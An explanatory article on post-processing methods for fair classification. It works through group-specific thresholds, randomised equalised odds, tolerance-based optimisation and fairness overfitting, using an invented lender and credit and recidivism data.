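# Post-processing methods for fair classification and their risk of overfitting

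## Background: scores, thresholds and measures of group fairness

In fair machine learning, post-processing means adjusting the scores or decisions of a trained classifier, without changing the classifier itself, so that chosen statistics agree across groups of people. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not, and it usually makes mistakes more often in some groups than in others. When a mistake can deny someone a loan, a job or their liberty, many people regard this difference as wrong. Cruz and Hardt (2023) note in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that the argument over unequal error rates goes back to the 1950s. Post-processing is among the simplest responses to unequal error rates, and is reputed to be hard to overfit because the whole adjustment may consist of two or four numbers.

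### From score to decision

Most classifiers of this kind first produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the outcome is for one person. The score is then compared with a threshold to make the decision. In the notation of *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), a person gets a positive decision exactly when f(x, s) ≥ τ, where f is the model, x the person's ordinary features, s the sensitive attribute (such as race or sex) and τ the threshold. A lender who raises τ turns away more people who would default, but also more who would have repaid.

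The best threshold depends on how serious each of the two mistakes is. Suppose a lender gains g on a loan that is repaid and loses l on a default. Lending to an applicant who will repay with probability p is worthwhile when p·g ≥ (1 − p)·l, so the threshold is l/(g + l), which equals 0.5 when g and l are equal.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, analyzed 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. These scores run from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly set the cutoff for prime-rate loans at 620. In the data, that cutoff corresponded to an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. If a lender breaks even at that cutoff, lending to someone who defaults costs it about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would have paid. They found that a single cutoff, applied without regard to race, left black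 applicants who would not have defaulted much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would not have defaulted.

An invented lender keeps the arithmetic small. It approves every applicant whose score is at least 0.5, and its applicants come from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 400 of 500 | 120 of 200 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 of 500 | 40 of 200 |
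| All applicants approved | 500 of 1,000 | 160 of 400 |

In the table, the lender knows whether the people it refused would have repaid, which a real lender seldom learns.

### What ought to be equal

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose actual outcome is positive. Here it is 0.50 in both groups, since half of each repay. Base rates often differ between real groups, and this causes much of the difficulty in the field.

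The true positive rate is the share of actual positives who receive a positive decision. It is 400/500 = 0.80 in group A and 120/200 = 0.60 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives who receive a positive decision, and it is 0.20 in both groups. So the lender approves defaulters at the same rate in both groups but approves repayers less often in group B.

Each of these rates is calculated from a single cell, which is the set of records that share one group and one actual outcome. The example has four cells, and the cell of repayers in group B holds 200 records. The lender estimates B's true positive rate from only those 200 records, however many customers it has overall, so changing the decision for one of them moves the rate by half a percentage point.

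*Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. The invented lender approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The fairness gap is the largest difference between any two groups in the statistic that should be equal, so here it is 0.10. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, follows a common research convention and treats a gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. Under the "four-fifths rule" from American employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's approval rate is exactly 80% of group A's, so the lender is at the threshold on both measures.

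Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Second, if the base rate of repayment differs between groups, even a perfect prediction of who will repay violates it.

They proposed two criteria that depend on the actual outcome. *Equal opportunity* holds when every group has the same true positive rate, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The lender's gap on this measure is 0.20, twice its gap in approvals. *Equalised odds* requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same for every group. Cruz and Hardt measure the violation by the larger of the two differences, which for this lender is again 0.20 because its false positive rates are equal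 across groups. A perfect forecast meets both criteria whatever the groups' base rates.

*Calibration within groups* concerns the score itself. It requires that, among members of any group who have score s, a share s are positive. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 people in a group with a score of 0.6, of whom 60 should be positive. For the lender, 120 of the 160 approved members of group B repay, so if its scores are calibrated, those 160 people have an average score of 0.75. The paper uses the case of a judge reading risk scores to explain why calibration matters. If a score of 0.6 meant something different for black and white defendants, the judge would have a reason to consider race when interpreting it. Calibration and equalised odds conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

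All of these measures can be computed from group, outcome, and score or decision, without using a person's other features. Hardt and colleagues call this property "oblivious" and warn that, because of it, meeting such a criterion does not show that a classifier is fair, since two quite different causal processes can produce identical statistics. The same property also makes it possible to correct the statistics without access to the model's internals.

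### Three places to intervene

Someone who wants to close a gap can change the data, the training or the outputs.

Pre-processing changes the training data. The lender might give more weight to repaid loans from group B, resample its records, or relabel some cases close to the decision boundary. In-processing builds the fairness requirement into model training, for instance through a penalty that grows as the groups' rates diverge. Another version trains a second model, the adversary, to infer a person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the adversary is correct. Post-processing changes how the lender uses the model's scores, without changing the data or the model. For example, the lender might approve members of group B with scores of 0.45 or higher.

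Post-processing has received the least attention from researchers. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications, of which 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing. Some used more than one.

Post-processing methods usually change some of the decisions until the group statistics meet the chosen fairness criterion. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) observe in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness* that these statistics are averages, so they come out the same whichever individuals in a cell get a new decision. The choice matters a great deal to the individuals, however, and many of the methods differ in how they make it.

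Organisations often use post-processing because they have no other option. Narla describes the ordinary situation of an organisation that did not build its own model. A vendor may retrain the model on its own schedule, or an online interface may return predictions without showing how they were produced. Such arrangements are common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, in which third parties had implemented a third of all AI use cases, up from 17% in 2022. That figure covers every use of AI in the firms, not only credit scoring, but it suggests that many firms depend on systems they cannot retrain. A lender in that position can still adjust the scores it receives. It needs a set of past scores with groups and outcomes to fit the adjustment, and then only the score and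 group of each new applicant to apply it.

Post-processing is also attractive because it can save computing time and engineering work. Cruz and Hardt timed several methods on American census data and found that exponentiated gradient reduction, a well-known in-processing method, took about ten times as long to fit as its base model alone. Post-processing also saves some engineering work because one implementation fits any model that produces scores. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that, because the base model is already trained, whoever tunes the adjustment has some freedom over which data to use. This convenience matters for the later discussion of overfitting.

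Most of these adjustments require each person's group membership at the time of decision, which the law may not allow. Benítez-Peña and colleagues mention that they often reduce predictive power or interpretability. Hardt and colleagues, who popularized the approach, advised using it only when better features and more data were no longer an option.

### Origins

The earliest methods that Hort and colleagues list were designed for specific kinds of model. In 2009 Pedreschi and colleagues lowered the confidence of discriminatory rules in rule-based classifiers, and in 2010 Calders and Verwer altered the probabilities in a naive Bayes model. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang (2012) introduced reject-option classification, which changes only decisions close to the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group. In 2016 Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced two criteria, equalised odds and equal opportunity,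 and a way to satisfy either using any existing score. In 2017 Pleiss and colleagues studied how far such criteria can be met while keeping the scores calibrated, and proposed a method that equalises one kind of error by withholding information about randomly chosen people.

### Overfitting a fairness gap

All of these methods learn their adjustment from a finite set of records, so they can overfit, doing well on the data used for fitting and worse on new data. Overfitting usually refers to accuracy, but here the fairness gap can also be larger on new data.

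Suppose the lender lowers the threshold for group B until 160 of the 200 repayers in its records pass. B's true positive rate in those records is now 0.80, the same as A's. Then 200 new repayers from group B apply, and 150 of them pass, a rate of 0.75. If A's rate is still 0.80, there is again a gap of 0.05. The gap can return without any change in people's behaviour, because the threshold fits the 200 repayers in the records slightly better than it fits the population they came from.

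Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define fairness overfitting as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. They trained neural networks on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants in the United States, with ordinary training and with three different fairness penalties. Every version showed fairness overfitting, most visibly when there were few training records, and some of the penalties doubled it relative to ordinary training. This is evidence against in-processing with large models, which have many parameters, but it doesn't show whether fitting only a pair of thresholds leads to similar overfitting.

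Hardt and colleagues set this danger aside. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, their method needs only eight quantities. For the invented lender, these are the numbers of people approved and refused in each of the four combinations of group and outcome. They expected samples to give very accurate estimates of these quantities if groups and outcomes were reasonably well balanced, so they treated the true values as known. Much depends on that balance. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis, that people who audit classifiers habitually treat a measured gap as a fact when it is an estimate, and that the estimate becomes very noisy as groups shrink.

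In one of Narla's experiments, a very small adjustment went wrong on new records. The task was to predict the mathematics results of 395 students, and the groups were the two sexes. The base model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and its gap in positive decisions was 0.235. Thresholds chosen to remove the gap raised it to 0.363 on the test records. Narla had chosen them on the forest's training records. The forest fitted those records without error, so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores for anyone else. When Narla chose the thresholds on held-out data, which had not been used to train the forest, the gap fell to 0.007.

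Even a method that fits only a few parameters can go wrong, at least when the data used to fit them are badly chosen. If a lender closes a gap between groups on its own records, the gap may reappear among future applicants.

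## Setting a different threshold for each group

The lender's simplest remedy is to keep its scores and lower the threshold for group B. The current threshold of 0.5 approves 120 of B's 200 repayers. A threshold of 0.4 approves 40 more, which raises B's true positive rate from 0.60 to 0.80, the same as A's. It also approves 30 defaulters who score between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Threshold for B | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
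|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.700 |
| 0.4 | 160 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.725 |

Accuracy rises here, which is unusual under a fairness constraint. It rises because 40 of the 70 people in the new band (57%), whom the lender had been refusing, repay, although their scores implied a chance below one half. Equal opportunity now holds, but equalised odds does not, because B's defaulters get loans more often than A's (0.35 against 0.20).

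### Choosing the common target

The lender could also have closed the gap from the other side, by raising the threshold for group A. The general procedure, which Hardt and colleagues set out, compares all such options:

1. For each group, compute the true and false positive rates at every candidate threshold.
2. Choose a common target for the statistic that has to match, such as a true positive rate of 0.80.
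3. For each group, read off the threshold at which the group reaches that target.
4. Add up the cost of the mistakes in all groups, repeat with other targets, and keep the cheapest.

Suppose a threshold of 0.6 for group A would approve 300 of its 500 repayers and 50 of its 500 defaulters. The lender could then get a true positive rate of 0.60 in both groups by moving A's threshold to 0.6 and leaving B's at 0.5. This would result in 370 mistakes (280 refused repayers and 90 approved defaulters). A target true positive rate of 0.80 in both groups would result in 310 (140 refused repayers and 170 approved defaulters). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the target of 0.80 is better.

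If a default costs 4.6 times as much as a lost good customer, as it did for Hardt and colleagues' hypothetical lender, the total cost becomes 922 for the target of 0.80 and 694 for the target of 0.60. The target of 0.60 is then cheaper, though it achieves equal opportunity by turning away 100 more good customers in group A and helping nobody in group B. Anyone who fits thresholds should therefore check which way the thresholds moved as well as the gap between the groups.

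### The ROC curve

Plotting the first step's results, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that nobody passes, and ends at (1, 1), where everybody passes. Group B's curve runs through (0.20, 0.60) and (0.35, 0.80), and group A's runs through (0.20, 0.80). Choosing people by lottery would give the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the further a curve rises above that diagonal, the better the scores separate repayers from defaulters.

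Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for every group, which means the same height on every group's curve. If scores are continuous, so that no sizeable set of people shares one, the true positive rate rises from 0 to 1 without jumps as the threshold falls. Each group can therefore reach any chosen rate with one fixed threshold. The same reasoning applies to demographic parity, because a group's approval rate also rises from 0 to 1 without jumps. That rate is the group's base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remaining share times its false positive rate.

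The lender doesn't need the curve for demographic parity. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) takes the overall positive rate and sets each group's threshold at the matching quantile of that group's scores. The invented lender approves 660 of 1,400 applicants, so it would approve the top 47% of each group. This method doesn't use outcomes, but the lender would need them to find out whether 47% is the cheapest common rate.

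Equalised odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. With one fixed threshold per group, this means finding a point that lies on every group's ROC curve. If two curves meet only at the ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one, the lender has to randomise some decisions to meet the requirement at any other point.

Moving one shared threshold does much less than setting a different one for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and their error rates differ at every shared threshold. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, tests a method that tunes one threshold for a weighted mix of fairness and accuracy. The tuned thresholds were between 0.39 and 0.46 instead of near 0.50, and accuracy stayed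 within 0.3 percentage points of the baseline. *Fairness Theatre* describes the method as weak.

Separate thresholds can greatly change the disparities between groups, but choosing them to meet a fairness criterion can reduce profit. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues analysed, a lender that maximises profit uses a different cutoff for each race, set at the score where 82% of people in that group do not default. A single cutoff for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8% and demographic parity 69.8%. Demographic parity reversed the original disparity, making it easier for black applicants who would not have defaulted to qualify than for non-defaulters of other races.

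### Ties and coarse scores

Real scores are rarely continuous. A set of records with m distinct scores allows only m + 1 thresholds that give different decisions, including the ones that pass everybody and nobody. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting rearrest, gives defendants a whole number from 1 to 10, so only nine thresholds separate some defendants from others.

Suppose the lender's vendor reports only the band each score falls in. Group B's true positive rate can then be 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, and nothing in between. If group A's rate were 0.75, the smallest possible gap would be 0.05. The same problem arises with demographic parity. Group B's approval rate jumps from 40% at a threshold of 0.5 to 57.5% at 0.4. To approve exactly 50%, as in group A, the lender would have to pick 40 of the 70 people in one band without being able to rank them by score.

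The lender can randomise among the tied people or accept a small gap, and both approaches are common. Even unrounded scores leave a little of this problem in any finite set of records, but it hardly matters in practice because the sampling error in the rates is usually larger.

The worst case is a base model that returns only yes or no, because two distinct values allow only three thresholds. Fairlearn, a widely used open-source Python library, used yes-or-no predictions by default until version 0.10. Its threshold optimiser now uses probabilities if the model provides them. Anyone who runs an old version or wraps a model without probabilities may be equalising groups almost entirely through randomisation without intending to.

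### How programs find the thresholds

By default, Fairlearn's optimiser tries 1,000 target values between 0 and 1. For each target, it finds the matching point on every group's curve and weights the groups by size. It then keeps the target that gives the best accuracy, or the best result on another objective the user has chosen. It aims for exact equality between groups, choosing at random between two neighbouring thresholds where necessary. In Fairlearn's example, which predicts hospital readmission for people with diabetes, the threshold for men is effectively 0.104. Women who score above 0.110 are always classified as positive, and those who score between 0.096 and 0.110 are classified at random. Since version 0.13, users can allow a tolerance instead of requiring exact equality, except for equalised odds.

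Responsibly, another Python toolkit, uses ternary search, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. It compares the loss at two targets inside the range, discards the part of the range beyond the target with the higher loss, and repeats. This is fast, but it relies on the loss having a single local minimum, and a jagged curve from few records may have several.

Cruz and Hardt wrote the search as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, so that it can also handle a tolerance for equalised odds. In their illustration, allowing a gap of 0.05 made randomising unnecessary. According to error-parity's *Overview*, their package also computes the whole curve of accuracy against tolerance, so a user can see how much accuracy would be lost by closing the last few hundredths of the gap.

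Jang, Shi and Wang (2022), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, avoid the jagged curve by fitting a smooth distribution to the scores in each cell and calculating the error rates from the areas beyond the threshold. They then adjust the thresholds step by step to minimise the squared error rate plus a weighted penalty for the squared gap. This avoids the problem of tied scores, but the thresholds can be poor if the distributions don't fit the scores well.

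*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, June 2026) presents a method that needs to search for only one number, t. The method starts from a known formula for the most accurate rule under demographic parity. With two groups and scores that are true probabilities, one group's threshold is 0.5 + t/(2p) and the other's is 0.5 − t/(2p), where p is the group's own share of the population. For the invented lender, p is 0.714 for A and 0.286 for B, so t = 0.04 gives thresholds of 0.528 for A and 0.43 for B.

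B's threshold moves two and a half times as far as A's because B is smaller. Raising B's approval rate by one percentage point means approving 4 more people, while lowering A's by one point means refusing 10 more. Approving 4 people who each have a 43% chance of repaying adds 4 × (0.57 − 0.43) = 0.56 expected mistakes. Refusing 10 people who each have a 52.8% chance adds 10 × (0.528 − 0.472), which is also 0.56. If the two figures differed, the lender could reduce expected mistakes by shifting some of the adjustment to the group with the lower figure.

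For equal opportunity, the thresholds are q/(2q − t) and q/(2q + t), where q is the share of the whole population that belongs to that group and is actually positive. In either case, the program first checks whether the gap at t = 0 is within the tolerance. If not, it uses binary search to find the smallest t that brings the gap within the tolerance. Users can change the tolerance later by repeating only this search, without changing the model.

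Sakata and Fukuchi's own contribution is a change to how the model is trained, before the thresholds are set. When the tolerance loosens, people nearest the strictest threshold are the first to get their more accurate decision back, and it makes the most difference for them. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model to concentrate scores near that threshold while still predicting well. They compared methods by the area of good combinations of accuracy and fairness that each one covered. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, their method scored 0.82, against 0.73 for the same search without this training. On Adult, a set of census records, the scores were 0.80 and 0.79, a difference well within the variation between runs. An in-processing method did better than both on two of the four datasets.

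The method handles only two groups and does not cover equalised odds. A lender that buys its scores can use the search but not the training step.

### The same score, a different decision

An applicant from group B with a score of 0.45 now gets a loan, and an applicant from group A with the same score does not. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object to this. They would apply one threshold to the most accurate risk estimates available, so that similarly risky people get similar treatment. If the estimates are right and mistakes are equally serious for everyone, a lender that uses different thresholds for each group rejects some applicants who are safer than others it accepts. They argue that unequal error rates mostly reflect how risk is spread within each group, and that they appear even when borderline cases are treated identically.

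Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness at all. In Long's example, a caving trip is dangerous for people over six feet tall, but the organisers know only the length of each person's stride. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. A single cutoff wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women who are short enough and 40 of the 80 men who are short enough. To equalise those rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall.

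The argument assumes that equal scores mean equal chances, which is often false. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves report that in Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a higher cutoff for women would treat equal risk equally. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) observes that setting different thresholds for this reason amounts to calibrating the scores and then using one threshold for all. The invented lender has the same problem with group B, whose members with scores from 0.4 to 0.5 repay 57% of the time.

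This defence justifies shifting the thresholds only as far as needed to correct miscalibration. In the credit data, a single threshold lost 0.7% of the possible profit, which suggests that a score near the threshold meant nearly the same thing for each race. Equal opportunity lost 7.2%, so most of the shift it requires needs some other justification.

Hardt and colleagues justify different thresholds by the errors a single threshold causes. A score can be calibrated for two groups and still be much less informative about one of them, as credit scores were for minority applicants. Good payers in that group are then harder to tell apart from people who would default, so they miss the cutoff more often. With one threshold, they are refused credit because the lender has poor information about them. Equal opportunity shifts the cost to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data.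 This seems a good reason for different thresholds when the groups' curves differ because of bad data, and a weaker one when they differ only because base rates do.

It is also somewhat unclear what "equally likely" means for an individual. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points to the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups at once, each with a different repayment rate, and calibration by race or sex does not establish which of these rates is that person's own chance of repaying. This doubt weakens Long's premise and the reply from miscalibration equally.

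Neither side holds that one threshold is always right. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be reasonable where the same mistake does more harm in one group, for example if detaining black defendants does more social harm. The stakes also affect which error rate is worth equalising. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours equal false positive rates for detention decisions, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. For a test that only leads to a second look, it suggests equal false negative rates may matter more.

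## Randomly changing decisions to equalise both error rates

Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 gave both of the lender's groups a true positive rate of 0.80 but left a gap between their false positive rates. Fixed thresholds can rarely close both gaps, because moving a group's threshold changes both of its rates. They can't in this case, because A's ROC curve runs above B's.

If two groups' curves cross, the thresholds at the crossing satisfy equalised odds, although Hardt and colleagues warn that this point may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) point out in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that with more than two groups, all the curves are very unlikely to meet at one point. Fixed thresholds also work when the curves coincide. Hardt and colleagues construct a case in which two groups' scores differ only by a constant, so thresholds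 that differ by the same constant equalise both error rates.

In most other cases the lender has to decide some applications at random. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this with the lowest expected loss, and their method is still a standard starting point. For example, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses randomised post-processing to equalise error rates and then examines conflicts with other criteria.

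### Flipping yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the vendor sends the lender only a decision for each applicant, without a score. The lender can then use three things: the decision, the applicant's group and a random draw. Hardt and colleagues call any rule built from these a *derived predictor*. For each group, the lender chooses two numbers: the probability p of keeping an approval, and the probability q of turning a refusal into an approval. The flip probabilities, with which it reverses a decision, are therefore 1 − p for approvals and q for refusals. The group's new rates are:

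- new true positive rate = p × (old true positive rate) + q × (1 − old true positive rate)
- new false positive rate = p × (old false positive rate) + q × (1 − old false positive rate)

At the extremes, the lender can refuse everyone in a group, approve everyone, follow every decision or reverse every decision. On the ROC plot, with the false positive rate first, these choices put group A at (0, 0), (1, 1), (0.20, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.20). All other values of p and q give points within the parallelogram that has these four corners. Group B's parallelogram has corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (0.20, 0.60) and (0.80, 0.40).

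Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must therefore lie inside both parallelograms. Of the points that do, the lender wants the one with the lowest expected cost of mistakes. The rates and this cost are all linear in the four unknowns (p and q for each group), so finding the point is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best common point for the invented lender is (0.20, 0.60), where B already is. To move A there, the lender keeps each of A's approvals with probability p and approves each of A's refused applicants with probability q, where 0.8p + 0.2q = 0.60 and 0.2p + 0.8q = 0.20. This gives p = 0.733 and q = 0.067.

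The lender refuses about 133 of A's 500 approved applicants at random, including 107 who would have repaid. It also approves about 33 of the 500 it had refused, and 27 of those default. A's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70. B's decisions don't change, so the lender has equalised the groups' error rates entirely by making more mistakes about A.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025) derive a formula in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* that leads to a second description of the same adjustment. The lender could ignore the model's decision for a random third of group A and approve a fifth of those people by lottery. Each applicant in A has the same chance of approval under either description, but the second shows more clearly how much information the lender discards.

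### Mixing two thresholds

Scores give the lender better options. It can randomly assign each member of a group to one of two thresholds. Suppose it applies a threshold of 0.6 to a random half of group A and 0.5 to the other half. Everyone who scores at least 0.6 gets a loan, everyone below 0.5 is refused, and those in between have an even chance of getting one. Group A's rates are then halfway between the rates at the two thresholds, at (0.15, 0.70).

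By varying the probability and at most two thresholds, the lender can place a group at any point between the diagonal and its ROC curve, and can also fill in any dents in the curve. Equalised odds is possible wherever the groups' regions overlap. The upper edge of the overlap follows the lowest curve at each false positive rate, so the group with the least informative scores there limits what the lender can achieve for everybody.

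For the invented lender, the best point in the overlap is (0.35, 0.80). B reaches it with its fixed threshold of 0.4. The point lies below A's curve, so A's decisions must be partly random. The lender can start from A's decisions at the old threshold of 0.5, keep each approval with probability 0.95 and approve each refused applicant with probability 0.20. A's true positive rate is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, and its false positive rate is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.35. Accuracy is now 0.725 in each group, up 2.5 percentage points for B and down 7.5 for A.

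Flipping A's decisions in this way can mean refusing an applicant with a score of 0.95. A mixture of two thresholds avoids this because chance affects only people who score between them. The band between the thresholds can still be wide, and many bands can produce the same pair of rates. In their credit study, Hardt and colleagues picked the band that contained the fewest people.

Jiang and Dobriban combine both techniques. They first choose target rates within each group's region, then search for the thresholds that require the fewest random flips to reach those targets. They had to flip about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and about 3% on ACSIncome, a large set of American census records. These figures exclude decisions changed by moving the thresholds, so they understate how many people get a different decision from the original one. Accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.61 on COMPAS and from 0.79 to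 0.69 on ACSIncome, but the task was harder than equalised odds alone because they also required similar approval rates and a similar share of correct approvals in every group.

### Permitting a gap

Much of the randomness comes from insisting on exact equality. The linear program of Cruz and Hardt lets groups differ by up to a tolerance r. Instead of one common point, it chooses a separate point for each group under two conditions:

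- Each group's point lies in the region that its own scores can reach.
- For every pair of groups, the true positive rates differ by at most r, and so do the false positive rates.

It picks the solution with the lowest total loss from mistakes among those that meet these conditions. For a finite set of records, each group's region is a polygon, so all the conditions are linear. Setting r to zero gives strict equalised odds.

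When r = 0.15, the hypothetical lender can leave A's threshold at 0.5 and set B's at 0.4. Each group then has its most accurate threshold, and no loan decision is randomised.

| Method | A: true / false positive rate | B: true / false positive rate | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 320 |
| Equalised odds, decisions only | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 420 |
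| Equalised odds, with scores | 0.80 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.35 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 385 |
| Gap of 0.15 permitted | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 310 |

A gap of 0.15 is larger than many people would accept. Smaller tolerances also help, because strict equality can keep all but one group below its best accuracy, while some slack lets each group move towards the edge of its region. A corner of the polygon corresponds to a fixed threshold, but a point along a side mixes two thresholds, so a relaxed solution may still involve some randomness when scores are coarse.

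### The cost in the credit data

Hardt and colleagues also measured what equalised odds costs on their credit scores, often called the FICO data after the company behind the best-known American score. They divided people into four groups (Asian, white, Hispanic and black) and counted a person as having defaulted after failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account. Of the policies they compared, equalised odds was the second most expensive:

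| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everybody (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds costs the lender 19.8% of its possible profit, nearly three times the 7.2% that equal opportunity costs. The scores predict default most accurately for white applicants. Equal opportunity still lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away white defaulters, whereas equalised odds makes it classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify. In a later analysis of the same data by Small and colleagues, that group was Hispanic applicants. A single fixed threshold decided their applications, while decisions for the other three groups had to be partly random.

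The profit shares are better for comparing the policies than for predicting a real lender's losses. At the usual cutoff, only about 2% of people default on a particular new loan, compared with 18% on any account. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because a higher default rate shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds more clearly.

### Objections to deciding by chance

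Many people find it hard to accept that a random draw should decide whether someone gets a loan, and researchers have raised several distinct objections. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, note that randomising wastes information the lender already has. They add that it is unfair within the group, since it selects the people affected by chance rather than by how uncertain their cases are.

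For example, Small and colleagues applied the two-threshold method to rescaled scores from the credit data. They found that a white applicant with a score of 25 and another with 49.5 each had a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being almost exactly as risky as the one with 25. Small and colleagues also object that some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, a probability that no white applicant could have. This objection seems weaker, because white applicants above the upper threshold were certain of a loan.

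Their remedy is to replace the constant probability between the thresholds with a curve that rises with the score. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 was then between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25, depending on the curve. Both error rates stayed practically equal across groups, and accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. This answers the complaint that similar people get very different chances, arguably better than a fixed threshold could. A threshold of 0.5 refuses everyone at 0.499 and approves everyone at 0.501, whereas a smooth curve gives both nearly the same chance.

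*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) observes that a random classifier may treat the same person differently each time, so someone who keeps applying will eventually be approved. If the lender makes a new draw for every application, a member of group A whom the model refuses has a 20% chance of approval each time and an 89% chance of at least one approval in ten attempts. The lender can prevent this by making one draw per person and reusing it, though the outcome still depends on luck.

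Another way to remove chance is to give everyone the decision that the randomised rule makes more likely. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) suggests this for a rule that is already almost deterministic, and notes that it may reduce accuracy or mildly violate the fairness constraint. The invented lender's rule keeps approvals in group A with probability 0.95 and refusals with probability 0.80, so always choosing the likelier outcome would restore the original decisions and the original gap.

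Randomising can also produce fewer errors than any fixed rule that meets the same fairness constraint. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) constructs a small example in which the only fixed rules that satisfy demographic parity are approving everyone and refusing everyone. Both are wrong half the time, while a randomised rule that satisfies demographic parity is wrong three times in eight. The example is artificial, but a lender is in a similar position if its vendor supplies only decisions or a few broad score bands.

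Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting more information about people who are hard to classify, instead of randomising their decisions. In one version, the decision-maker sets a different number of questions for each group. In the other, it keeps asking about each individual until the estimated probability is high or low enough to decide. They tested both on records of Mexican household poverty, German credit and heart disease, limiting the average number of questions per person. For most combinations of error rates they examined, both versions equalised the two rates with fewer mistakes than randomisation at the same limit, and the individual version usually did best.

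This only partly answers the objection about waste. A decision-maker that asks less about the easy group also chooses to know less than it could, and the comparison favours such methods because it makes information scarce. On a fourth dataset, the Adult census records, the method could not equalise both rates. The method also needs a model that can make predictions from incomplete answers, so a lender that buys finished scores can't use it without the vendor's help.

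### Making one group worse off

When the invented lender has only yes-or-no decisions, 100 fewer repayers in group A get loans and nobody in group B gains. Noriega-Campero and colleagues remark that neither group would prefer this outcome to the original. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else.

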